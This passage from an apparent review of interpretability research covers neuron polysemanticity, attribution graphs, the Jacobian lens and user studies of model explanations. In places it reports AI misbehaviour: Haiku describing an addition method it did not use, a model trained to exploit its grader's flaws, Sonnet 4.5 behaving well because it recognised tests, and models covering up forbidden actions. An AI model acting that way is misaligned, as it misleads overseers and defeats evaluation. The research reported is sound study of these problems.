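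In October, Cammarata, now at the interpretability company Goodfire, went further and disowned the evidence from InceptionV1. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* attributes most of the apparent mixing to an outdated architecture and weak tools.

To see what a neuron responds to, researchers had a program adjust an image step by step until it activated the neuron as strongly as possible. InceptionV1's training photos contained so many animals that these images tended to acquire whiskers and fur whatever the neuron responded to, according to *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* (高, 2026), an account of Cammarata's essay. To correct for this, Cammarata's team kept the program's images closer to real photos in how they activated the network. They also looked at what pushed each neuron's activation furthest below its normal level.

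With these changes, the cat-and-car neuron turned out to respond to V shapes. Flames, the pointed faces of foxes and the water jets of a fireboat activate it, while round things such as wheels and balls suppress it. The dog neurons that received the signal for "car" respond to symmetrical objects facing the camera, which include the fronts of cars as well as the faces of dogs. Cammarata adds that superposition would require a later neuron to recover "car" from that combination of dog neurons, and that none does.

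Cammarata tested the role of architecture by retraining InceptionV1 with ordinary improvements from later designs, meant to help deep layers learn. He kept the network's size and training photos the same. Almost none of the neurons in the original last layer were easy to interpret, but 99–100% were in the new version. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also easy to interpret. In smaller versions, a single neuron might represent all kinds of car, while larger versions had separate neurons for different kinds.

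This is strong evidence against reading much into the old InceptionV1, since a change unrelated to the number of neurons removed most of the mess. It is weaker evidence against superposition in general. In one test, Cammarata cut a layer from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network. According to 高, the ten neurons did not mix unrelated things. One of them covered curves at angles that ten separate neurons had handled before. But nearly every photo contains curves, and superposition should be most useful for rare concepts, so this was not the hardest test available.

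Cammarata attributes most polysemantic neurons to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron comes to detect new but related things in small steps. One language-model neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally the phrase "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". This history explains the connection, but someone who does not know it still has to interpret a neuron that responds to seemingly unrelated things.

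### Which activations matter

In the open-weight language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata counts each neuron's positive and negative activations separately, as two "poles". Preliminary audits suggest that about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood.

This 90% is not directly comparable with the 1.7% and the median of 0 from 2023, because the models and units differ. If 90% of poles have one main job, and a neuron's two poles are independent, then both poles have one main job in about 81% of neurons. Even those neurons may have two jobs, one for each sign, like the neuron for V shapes and round things. The figure also depends on how a job is defined. Cammarata notes that each neuron responds to more related things when weak activations are included. For example, a neuron for Donald Trump also responds weakly to MAGA hats.

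Bricken and colleagues deliberately included weak activations. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion study to Cammarata's essay, argues that such activations contribute little to the performance of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model contains many small networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. For every token, Tigges and colleagues set the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen experts to zero, and the model's loss rose by 2.9%.

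For a model with a loss of 2, a 2.9% rise means it typically gives the correct next token about 6% less probability. That is a small drop for removing more than nine-tenths of the activations, but Bushnaq's warning applies here too, since a small rise in loss can undo a lot of expensive training.

Tigges and colleagues then grouped each neuron's strong activations by which other neurons cause and use them. Most neurons had a single group, or one that far outweighed the rest. A few had separate roles, such as a neuron for Colorado that occasionally represents tornadoes, and the researchers accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

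They also had AI agents describe each neuron and tested the descriptions in several ways. In one test, a language model used the description to judge whether the neuron would fire in a given passage, and it was right 95% of the time. But the negative cases were random text, which makes the task easy and raises the score, just as obvious negative cases raise an AUC. For example, the description "Colorado" would separate passages about Colorado from random ones even if the neuron responds to any state in the Rocky Mountains.

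A harder test starts by switching a neuron off, which makes the model's predictions worse. The researchers then replace the missing activations with ones that a language model guesses from the neuron's description. For strong activations, the guesses repaired 73% of the most damage the method could have repaired. This test partly addresses the problem that Heap and colleagues raised. A random network makes no good predictions to damage, so a description can only do well if the trained model uses the neuron roughly as described. Agents could also write text that activated neurons more strongly than any text in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

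### What a neuron adds to the output

A neuron can fire in different situations and have the same effect in each. In a transformer, each neuron multiplies its activation by a fixed list of numbers and adds the result to the residual stream, a running total that every layer reads from and adds to. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 2026) therefore examines what neurons add as well as what makes them fire. It translates the additions into words with the J-lens, which *Circuits Updates* (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026) describes as a tool for reading out the concepts a model represents in its middle layers.

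One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B promotes the output "John" when the text is about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and when it is about the author of the Gospel of John. The neuron looks polysemantic if we consider only its inputs, because the two topics are unrelated, but its output is the same for both. An automated description of when the neuron activates did not mention "John".

Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. The same neuron could still add different concepts in different texts, such as Colorado in one and tornadoes in another. Their finding is often good enough for tracing a single answer, but not for giving a neuron a label that holds everywhere.

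The older objection that models spread each fact over many neurons is correct, since researchers usually had to change many neurons at once to make a model get a fact wrong. But these neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so a reader can still make sense of them together.

### Larger models and stranger inputs

The 2.9% result came from one model. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) tested 23 open models to find how many neurons each needs if its loss may rise by the same 2.9%. The table covers the four families of ordinary models, in which every neuron is available for every token.

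| Family | Parameters, smallest to largest model | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

In each family, larger models need a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3 the share falls from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the total number of neurons grows 36-fold, so the number a reader would have to consider for each token still rises about twentyfold. These shares are well above the 7.8% that Tigges and colleagues kept, but their figure excludes the shared expert, a part of the model that runs on every token and that they did not cut. With it included, their method keeps about 18% of the active neurons, though ranking all the neurons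 together could reduce this to 12%.

The router may make some neurons look more specialized than they are. If a router sends only legal text to one expert, a neuron in that expert might seem to respond only to legal text because it never receives anything else. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with a simple clustering program instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective, so much of their apparent selectivity came from the sorting. Nobody has yet run this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues used, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token itself.

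Another objection is that researchers test neuron descriptions on text that is too ordinary. AI safety researchers want to understand models partly to anticipate strange behavior, which is most likely on strange inputs. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) suggests testing descriptions on gibberish, on prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, and on new patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt. An explanation should also predict more than a person could from the prompt alone. The X-ray networks that recognized hospitals looked accurate until someone tested them on images from elsewhere, and a neuron's description could fail in the same way.

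### What counts as one job

"V shapes" covers cat faces, car fronts and flames, but with enough effort a reader could find a phrase to cover almost any list. A phrase is useful if it predicts cases beyond those used to write it. "V shapes" is a better description than "cats and cars" by this test, because only "V shapes" explains why a jet of water activates the neuron.

People can also miss a real concept because they don't have a word for it. A comment on *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes a hypothetical neuron whose activation rises when a system gets warmer and also when two separate gases mix. Entropy, a physical measure of disorder, increases in both cases, but someone who had never heard of it would call the neuron polysemantic.

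The share of neurons that represent only one thing depends partly on who interprets them, and Gurnee and colleagues thought in 2023 that no firm conclusions about this share were possible. Cammarata warns against taking the 90% figure too precisely, and inneratom-ai plans a separate labeling study to test that figure.

Other researchers still find that single neurons mix concepts. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* reports that even the neurons most important for a given concept consistently respond to others, though each concept tends to produce activations of a different size. For example, a neuron's activation might be about 2 for one concept and about 5 for another, so someone who knows both ranges could often tell which concept is present. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 review of the field, still describes neurons as often polysemantic and treats directions as a better unit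 of study.

The two views can both be partly right, because they may apply to different parts of the model. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons. The residual stream needs compression much more, because it has to carry the results of every layer in a limited space. Linsefors argues that if neurons used superposition as well, the interference would drown out the signal. On this view, a person could understand what each neuron does and still find the information passed between neurons hard to separate.

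### From readable neurons to a readable model

If Cammarata is right and almost every neuron has a short, accurate description, the network would be much closer to decomposable, because people would understand what its parts mean, but it would not be simulatable. The largest Gemma 3 model uses about 286,000 neurons to produce each token, which is a word or part of one. Just reading the descriptions of those neurons, at one second each, would take more than three days.

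Descriptions of single neurons also leave out how the neurons combine. When both inputs are on, the counting network's output, h1 − 2·h2, is 0, but a network with the same two hidden units and the output h1 + h2 gives 3. Knowing what the units stand for is not enough to tell the two networks apart. In a large model, each neuron depends on thousands of such weights, including some small "interference weights" that link unrelated neurons.

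The descriptions are approximate too. A guess that repairs 73% of the damage from one missing neuron may be good enough while every other neuron runs normally. But to simulate the whole model, a person would have to replace every neuron with a guess, and errors in early layers would feed into later ones.

Readable neurons are more useful for narrower questions. If a neuron in one of the X-ray networks had responded only to the metal token at the edge of the image, someone reading the neuron descriptions could have noticed it before the network was tested on X-rays from Indiana. They could then have switched the neuron off to see whether the pneumonia predictions changed. But failing to find such a neuron would not have shown that the network ignored the hospital, because it might have spread that information over many neurons with harmless-looking descriptions.

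## How far whole computations can be traced

The number of connections in a network is one obstacle to working out how its parts produce an answer together. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) rewrote language models in terms of readable features, about a hundred of which are active at each token. A 20-token prompt therefore has about 2,000 active features, which can form up to two million pairs.

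A network may also reach one answer by several routes at once. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024. Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". One route goes from Dallas to Texas to Austin, and another goes straight from Dallas to Austin. Almost every prompt in the study had parallel routes, so finding one route doesn't fully explain an answer.

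A part's effect can also depend on the rest of the prompt. Haiku's features for "4 + 5" normally push it to output 9. When the prompt is "(4 + 5) * 3", other features signal that the problem has more steps, and the same features for "4 + 5" help to produce 27. The label "adds 4 and 5" is right both times, but a reader can't predict the model's output from it.

### Tracing a single answer

Anthropic's researchers deal with these problems by explaining one output token at a time. They draw an attribution graph, a diagram that shows which features influenced which others as the model produced that token.

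They start by replacing part of the model with something easier to read. A transformer contains layers of neurons, which process each token separately, and attention layers, which bring in information from earlier tokens. The researchers replace only the neurons. Their substitute, called a cross-layer transcoder, resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it learns to predict the neurons' output from their input instead of rebuilding one set of activations. Each of its features takes its input at one layer and can add to the output of that layer and all later ones. The substitute's output for layer ℓ is

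ŷ_ℓ = W_1→ℓ a_1 + W_2→ℓ a_2 + … + W_ℓ→ℓ a_ℓ,

where a_k lists the feature activations at layer k and each W is a table of learned weights. Training reduces the gap between ŷ_ℓ and the neurons' real output, with a penalty that keeps most features switched off. The version for Haiku has 30 million features.

Ameisen and colleagues ran such a substitute in place of all the neurons in a smaller, 18-layer model, and its most probable next token matched the original's in only 50% of cases. The test left out tokens that the original got wrong or predicted with at least 80% confidence, so agreement on ordinary text is probably higher.

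To study a particular prompt, the researchers therefore add back whatever the substitute got wrong, as "error nodes". They also copy the original model's attention patterns, which determine how much information each token receives from the tokens before it. The substitute's output then matches the original model's exactly, but only because of these corrections. Nobody can interpret the error nodes, and a matching output doesn't guarantee that the substitute works the same way as the model.

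The next step is to measure each feature's influence on later ones. With the corrections fixed, this is a multiplication:

influence of s on t = activation of s × weight from s to t.

The influences on a feature add up to its total input. If s has an activation of 2 and a weight of 0.4 to t, it contributes 0.8 to t's input. If the only other contribution is −0.3, the total input to t is 0.5.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of these influences, so a program prunes the graph to the nodes and connections that matter most to the output. Pruning typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes and leaves a graph that explains 20% less of the behavior. That graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections. The researchers simplify it further by grouping related features by hand and naming each group, which depends on their judgment.

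Finally, the researchers tested the graph on the original model. In the Dallas example, they suppressed the Texas features and switched on California features found with a similar prompt about Oakland. Haiku then answered "Sacramento". If it had used only the direct route from Dallas to Austin, the swap should have made no difference.

Not every check of this kind is independent evidence. Lindsey and colleagues hold activations fixed up to a chosen layer, so some effects before that layer agree with the graph automatically. They therefore give most weight to changes in the model's output.

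### How Haiku adds 36 and 59

To find out what Haiku's addition features respond to, the researchers gave the model all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted each feature's activation for every pair. A feature that depends only on the last digits shows up as a regular grid, and one that depends on the approximate total shows up as a diagonal band.

For 36 + 59, the attribution graph has two main routes. One estimates the size of the answer by combining "something near 36" with "something near 60", which leads to a feature for sums near 92. The other works out the last digit. In this route, a feature for adding a number that ends in 6 and a number that ends in 9 leads to a feature for sums that end in 5.

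Neither route is enough by itself, but together they give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to the estimate of 92. Numbers that end in 5 are ten apart, so the estimate can be off by almost 5 and still lead to the right answer. The last-digit route resembles the addition table that children memorize at school, but the tens digit comes from the estimate instead of from carrying a 1, as children are taught to do.

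The researchers then asked Haiku how it had got 95. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, "carried the 1, then added the tens". The researchers traced the answer again in this longer conversation and found the same features for rough size and last digits as before. The method Haiku described gives the right answer to any sum, so a person could use it to predict the model's correct outputs, but the description isn't faithful to the calculation in the graph.

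Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the mismatch comes from training. The model learns to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations in its training text, but it learns to add through whatever weight changes lower the loss, and training doesn't require its explanations to match its method.

The feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" was also active in text that doesn't look like arithmetic. In a table of astronomical measurements, it was active where a period of 38 or 39 minutes had started at minute 6, so the end time was likely to be minute 45. In a list of citations, it helped to predict that volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* came out in 1995. The 9 comes from 1959, the year before the journal's first volume. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for "ends in 9 plus ends in 9", the predicted year changed to 1998, as expected if the feature adds last digits.

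### What an attribution graph misses

Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from attribution graphs for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published successful cases, and they say even those capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The addition graph is good evidence that Haiku can add in this way, but it can't show how often Haiku does so.

The method's biggest gap is attention. It copies the attention patterns from the original model, so it can trace information from one token to another but can't show why the model moved it. When Haiku gives the opposite of "small", for example, features for "opposite" seem to help by changing the attention patterns, but the graph leaves out this step, which is one of the most important in the calculation.

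It is also hard to tell why a feature is missing. When Haiku wrote rhyming couplets, features for a possible last word, such as "rabbit", were sometimes active before the second line began. The researchers switched on "rabbit" or "green" features in 25 poems, and 70% of the new lines ended in the chosen word. But they found features like these in only about half the poems they investigated. In the others, Haiku may not have planned a rhyme, or the substitute may have had no feature for the word.

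Parallel routes create another difficulty. It appeared in a model that other researchers had trained to exploit flaws in the program that graded its answers. One supposed flaw was a preference for recipes with chocolate. When asked for the best ingredient in soup, the model answered "Chocolate". Most of the influence on this answer came through ordinary recipe features, and only a little through features that represented the grader's flaws. Yet suppressing the features for the grader's flaws changed the answer to "vegetables". A small influence in a graph can therefore decide the outcome, so pruning by size alone would be risky.

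### Connections that mean nothing

An attribution graph applies to one prompt. To describe the model in general, researchers would have to read the connections between its features directly, since these are the same for every prompt, but many of the connections are misleading.

In the three-concept network from the previous section, anything that adds 1 to A also changes the reading for B by −0.5, because the same two neurons store both. Someone who saw only that connection might conclude that A suppresses B, even though the two are unrelated and only share space. In a transformer, features share space in the residual stream. Researchers call a connection that arises from this sharing an interference weight if it is irrelevant to the model's behavior or makes its predictions worse.

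*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (2026) finds interference weights in a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. Rewriting the model as direct connections between tokens, positions, features and outputs increased the number of weights to about 331 million. In one test, the model had to complete the word "ACETYLCHOLINE" after the letters "IN". The largest direct connection from "IN" to an output favored "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. That connection can only make predictions worse, but it does little damage because other parts of the model outweigh it.

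The researchers measured each weight's effectiveness, which is how much it changes the model's output probabilities, and its helpfulness, which is how much the loss rises when they remove it. A harmful weight has negative helpfulness. Helpful and harmful weights occurred at every size, so looking for large weights doesn't identify the important connections. Sorting by effectiveness worked better. The connection from "IN" to "utions" was about a thousand times less effective than the most effective connections from "IN", and the correct ending, "E", rose to second place.

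Even a large, consistent pattern of weights can mislead. One feature was active on line breaks, but its largest positive weights came from positions in the text, which suggested that it responded to how far along the text was. A route through the attention layer also depended on position and nearly canceled this effect, so their combined contribution was roughly the same at every position.

Removing the least effective 70% of the weights raised the loss by only 0.01, so the model typically gave the correct token about 1% less probability. Removing 85% raised the loss by 0.1, or about 10% less probability. But the remaining 15% of the 331 million weights is still about 50 million, 17 times as many as the original model has. The study also finds that even the most effective weights outnumber the original parameters. A list of weights without interference would therefore still be longer than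 a list of the original model's parameters, though each entry might be easier to understand. Choosing better features or training a network to have few connections from the start might shorten it.

### The Jacobian lens

Identifying the concepts a model represents partway through a calculation is a less ambitious aim than tracing every connection. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic, July 2026) introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which turns the activations at a middle layer into a ranked list of words.

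The J-lens extends an older tool called the logit lens. A language model's last step multiplies the final layer's residual stream by a fixed table of weights, W_U, to get a score for every token. The logit lens applies that step to a middle layer, as if every layer represented concepts in the same way. The J-lens corrects for how representations change between layers before applying it.

To work out the correction, the researchers calculate how a small change to each number in the middle layer would change each number in the final layer, at the current token and at later ones. The table of these slopes is called a Jacobian. Averaging it over a thousand prompts gives a table J_ℓ for each layer ℓ, and for a middle-layer activation h_ℓ the word scores are

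lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ)),

where norm rescales the numbers and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The averaging matters because a concept may affect the output in a special way in one prompt. The average shows which words an activation tends to make the model more likely to say, now or later, across many contexts.

When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and "introspect deeply", it simply counted to five. The lens showed "halfway" and "done" at the middle layers, though neither word was in the prompt or the answer. In another case, the lens showed that the model had represented suspicious search results as a prompt injection, which is text that someone plants to take control of a model.

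Words in a readout might have no effect on the answer, so the researchers also changed the activations behind them. When they suppressed these representations, the model still wrote fluently but struggled with more complex reasoning. *J-Space*, an explanation of the method, describes a test in which researchers altered the model's internal representation of a text's language, which was Spanish. The model then changed its answer to a question that depended on the language, giving "Victor Hugo", a French author, but it still continued the passage in good Spanish. It therefore seems to represent the language in at least two ways, and the intervention disrupted only one of them.

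In its basic form, the J-lens can show only concepts that fit in a single token, and its readings from roughly the first third of the model are mostly uninterpretable. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* treats its readings as a useful approximation of the concepts a model is working with, which may differ from the real ones. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* compared the J-lens with the logit lens on two small, old models, and the J-lens did worse at all 11 layers tested in one and at 22 of 23 in the other. GPT-2 is very different from Sonnet 4.5, so this doesn't refute the original results, but it suggests that the method may not work on every model.

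One source of noise is that some token positions distort the average. In October 2026, Ayonrinde and Lindsey reduced this problem by sorting activations into clusters, computing a Jacobian for each cluster and giving little weight to clusters with poor readings. Their version showed the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably.

James Golden points out that the J-lens finds the variables in a calculation but reveals little about how the model computes them. When a model adds 36 + 59, even a perfect lens that showed "95" at a middle layer wouldn't reveal the separate routes the model uses to compute the sum's rough size and its last digit.

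### Whether to aim for complete understanding

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) that it had stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer networks. The team had been disappointed by progress towards that goal, including its own. It now chooses a practical safety problem, tries the simplest method first and measures whether it works.

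Some of their reasons are technical. Sparse autoencoders leave substantial errors that show no sign of disappearing. Networks also "self-repair": when researchers switch off one part, other parts compensate, so the test understates what that part was doing. An attribution graph explains only one token, but models increasingly work as agents that take many steps and use tools, and an agent's mistake may depend on thousands of tokens.

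Their main example of the practical approach comes from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in 0% of cases in the company's usual safety tests, partly because it was good at recognizing tests. Researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in the model's activations that represented being tested. When they subtracted this direction, the rate of misbehavior rose to about 8%. They didn't need to know how the model recognized a test, and sparse autoencoders did no better than this simple method.

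Nanda and colleagues don't want all ambitious work to stop, and they concede that it might succeed with more time and money. Nanda himself is more pessimistic. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him for the podcast *80,000 Hours*, reports that Nanda considers the most ambitious version of the field "probably dead".

Anthropic's interpretability team changed its priorities a year later. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 3, 2026), Lindsey explained that the team had long aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact. It now concentrates on work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, while continuing some basic research. Lindsey writes that the team made the change because investigators urgently need to know why models have attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden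 actions, and because the written reasoning of newer models may become a less reliable guide. These reasons aren't evidence that complete understanding is impossible.

Critics of the practical turn think it could prevent the discoveries that would make complete understanding possible. In the comments on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one researcher argues that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted the uses of their theories, and that a rule requiring research to prove useful within ten years would have served them badly. Another replies that most progress comes from small improvements. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that if every method is judged by whether it beats simpler techniques that don't look inside the model, the methods that survive will be those that score well on the task, whether or not they help anyone understand the network.

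Safety is also an argument for the older goal. Subtracting one direction exposed behavior that researchers already had reason to look for. To show that a model has no other hidden cause of bad behavior, they would need a much more complete account of the model, which attribution graphs with unexplained error nodes can't provide.

It is hard to put a single number on how much researchers understand today, but Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center wrote in October 2026 that they understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models, according to Newsroom America's *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). This is compatible with satisfying insight on a quarter of prompts, because each of those successes explained only a few of the mechanisms in one model. The November 2026 survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* warns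 that the gap between what models can do and what people understand about them may widen as models grow. It includes the practical and ambitious programs among six directions for the field, and lists as an open problem the question of when anyone needs to understand a model's mechanisms at all.

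## Experiments with people who use models and explanations

To test whether understanding a model helps its users, researchers show some people the model's workings or an explanation, show others only its outputs, and compare how well the groups predict the model, use its advice and catch its mistakes. In these experiments, seeing a very short formula made a model much easier to predict, but seeing a formula or an explanation didn't reliably lead to better decisions.

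### Apartment prices with the formula shown or hidden

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues ran four experiments with 3,800 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks. Participants estimated what apartments on New York's Upper West Side had sold for, with help from a linear model. They all saw the same eight facts about each apartment and, with one exception, the same predicted price. Some had a model that used two of the facts, and others had one that used all eight. The researchers either showed the model's weights or hid them.

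The two-input model was

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000.

For an apartment with one bathroom and 925 square feet, it gives $1,015,000. The screen showed predictions rounded to the nearest $100,000.

In the first experiment, 1,250 people practiced on ten apartments and then worked through twelve new ones. For each new apartment, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and then estimated the price themselves. A fifth group had no model.

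People who saw the two-input formula guessed the model's predictions best. The published statistics imply a lead of almost 0.9 standard deviations over the other groups with a model, above the 0.8 that psychologists conventionally call a large effect. But people who saw the eight-input formula did worse than those who saw no formula. One possible reason is that this formula subtracted money for each additional room, to correct for overlap with the number of bedrooms, and people may have thought the subtraction was a mistake.

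Being able to predict the model did not help people use it. On ordinary apartments, people who saw the two-input formula followed the model's predictions no more closely than people who used the eight-input model with its workings hidden. Following the predictions more closely would have improved their estimates, because the model was more accurate than they were. Every group with a model estimated prices better than the group without one, but the four versions of the model helped about equally, so seeing the formula had no measurable benefit beyond the prediction itself.

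The last apartment tested whether people would catch a bad prediction. It had one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet, and the two-input formula priced it too high, at $1,516,000, because it adds $350,000 per bathroom however few bedrooms there are. People who saw a formula, long or short, corrected this mistake less than people who did not. Judging from the published variance figures, their estimates were about $37,000 closer to the model's price on average, or 0.2 standard deviations. The effect is small, but it is the opposite of what advocates of transparency would expect. For a less unusual apartment, with one bedroom and two bathrooms, showing the formula did not significantly change how far people's estimates were from the model's.

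New York prices might have confused people from elsewhere, so the researchers repeated the experiment with 750 new participants and prices divided by ten. The results were nearly the same, but the effect on the trap apartment was somewhat larger, at about 0.3 standard deviations.

### Why a visible formula can hide a mistake

Anyone who studies the formula can see that it overvalues bathrooms, and the researchers designed the trap by studying it. The participants had the same formula, but they were busy estimating one price after another.

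Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues propose two explanations. One is information overload, in which the displayed weights distract people from the apartment's strange layout. The other is anchoring, the tendency of a number already in view to pull later estimates towards it. Each participant guessed what the model would predict before estimating the price themselves. Those who saw the formula could work out that the model would predict a high price, and that guess stayed on the screen. Those who did not see it often assumed that the model would allow for the odd layout, so they guessed too low, which may have pulled their own estimates down, in the right direction. If anchoring is the explanation, seeing the formula made people worse at correcting the model because it helped them predict its output.

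In the third experiment, 1,000 new participants priced all twelve apartments before they heard about any model. They then saw the model's predictions and could revise their prices. This time, showing the formula did not make people any worse at correcting the model's mistakes. The researchers also measured the "weight of advice",

|final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|.

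Someone who starts at $1.0 million, sees a prediction of $1.4 million and moves to $1.1 million has a weight of advice of 0.25. The average weight was about the same for the visible two-input model and the hidden eight-input model. Labeling the hidden model's predictions as coming from a human expert also made no significant difference.

The fourth experiment, with 800 people, used only the two-input model and dropped the step in which people guessed its prediction. For two trap apartments, half the participants saw a red message warning that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual. Without the message, people who saw the formula stayed closer to the model's excessive prices than those who didn't, as before, by about 0.35 standard deviations. Because the guessing step had been dropped, an earlier guess cannot explain this gap. With the message, the gap vanished on one apartment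 and fell to about 0.16 standard deviations on the other, where it was not statistically significant.

This fits the overload explanation but does not prove it. The message told everyone to take the layout into account, so it could have closed the gap whatever the cause.

A readable formula can therefore help a developer looking for faults but hinder a user pricing one apartment. Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, who both worked on the apartment study, argue in *A Human-Centered Agenda for Intelligible Machine Learning* that designers should first ask who needs to understand a system and why.

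### Explanations of black boxes

The apartment model was simple enough to need no separate explanation, but people who use neural networks usually get a post-hoc one. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) tested whether five kinds of explanation helped people predict the outputs of two networks. The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. One network classified movie reviews as positive or negative, and the other used facts such as a person's education to predict whether they earned more than $50,000 a year.

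In the forward test, students studied 16 examples with the network's outputs and predicted its output on new cases. They then studied the same examples with explanations and predicted the same new cases again. The researchers chose cases so that the network was wrong half the time. A student who ignored the network and judged each review correctly would therefore score only 50%. In the counterfactual test, students saw an input and the network's output, and predicted the output for an edited version of the input, first without an explanation and then with one.

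The explanations worked as follows:

- LIME fits a small linear model to the network's behavior around one input and lists the words or facts with the most weight.
- Anchor gives a rule, such as "the review contains this word", under which the output will very probably stay the same.
- The prototype method shows a similar example that the network has learned to compare new cases with.
- The decision-boundary method edits the input step by step until the output changes.
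- The composite method combines all four.

Before seeing explanations, students correctly predicted the network's output 62.7% of the time on reviews and 70.7% on income. The table combines both tests and shows the change in students' accuracy and their average rating of each explanation from 1 to 7.

| Method | Change on reviews (points) | Change on income (points) | Rating on reviews | Rating on income |
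|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3 | 4.8 | 5.4 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 | 3.9 | 5.0 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | 4.5 | 4.2 |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | 3.9 | 4.6 |
| Composite | +3.8 | +0.3 | 4.5 | 5.1 |

Only LIME's gain on income was statistically significant, with a 95% margin of 8.8 points either way. When Hase and Bansal grouped the same answers by type of test, the prototype method raised accuracy on the counterfactual test by 9.5 points, with a margin of 8.6. Two of the 20 comparisons were therefore significant, and chance alone would produce about one. The margins are also so wide that the study could have missed real gains of several points, so it cannot show that the other methods are useless.

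One failure shows why even a correct explanation may not help. The network classified a review calling a film "bittersweet" as positive, and Anchor explained this with a rule whose only condition was that word. In the edited review, "bittersweet" became "teary" and two other words changed. The rule only covered reviews that contained "bittersweet", so the students could not use it to predict how the network would classify the edited one. The network switched to negative, and only 7 of the 13 answers students gave after seeing the explanations were right.

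The students' ratings did not indicate which explanations worked. On reviews, a rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points, which is compatible with no relationship. The composite explanations were among the best rated on income but barely changed accuracy. Asking users whether they understand a model therefore cannot replace testing whether they can predict its output.

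### Whether a person and a model do better together

Many studies had found that explanations made people more accurate when they worked with an AI. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noticed that the AI in these studies was more accurate alone than the people working with it. In one study, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% with the AI, but the AI alone was right 87.0% of the time. Any explanation that persuades people to copy such an AI will improve their results, whether or not they understand it.

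Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good. They recruited 1,626 people online to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer logic questions from a law school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions. Participants earned money for each correct answer, plus a bonus on the reviews for getting more than 90% right, which nobody could do by always copying the AI.

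Everyone who had the AI's help saw its answer and its confidence. Some groups also saw an explanation, which was highlighted words on the reviews and a short written argument on the logic questions. On beer reviews, people were 82% accurate alone, 89% with the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% when they also saw the words that counted most towards the AI's answer. People with the AI's help were more accurate than either people or the AI alone, but adding the explanation did not improve their accuracy. The other two tasks showed the same pattern, and explanations written by a human expert did not significantly improve on the AI's own.

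Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong. On beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's chosen answer raised people's accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong. On book reviews, people did better with the explanation even when the AI was wrong, perhaps because most of its mistakes there were easy to see.

Overall accuracy can stay the same while people get worse at catching an AI's mistakes, which is often what they are there to do. If the AI is right 84% of the time, a gain of one percentage point in people's accuracy on the cases it gets right cancels a loss of about five points on the cases it gets wrong.

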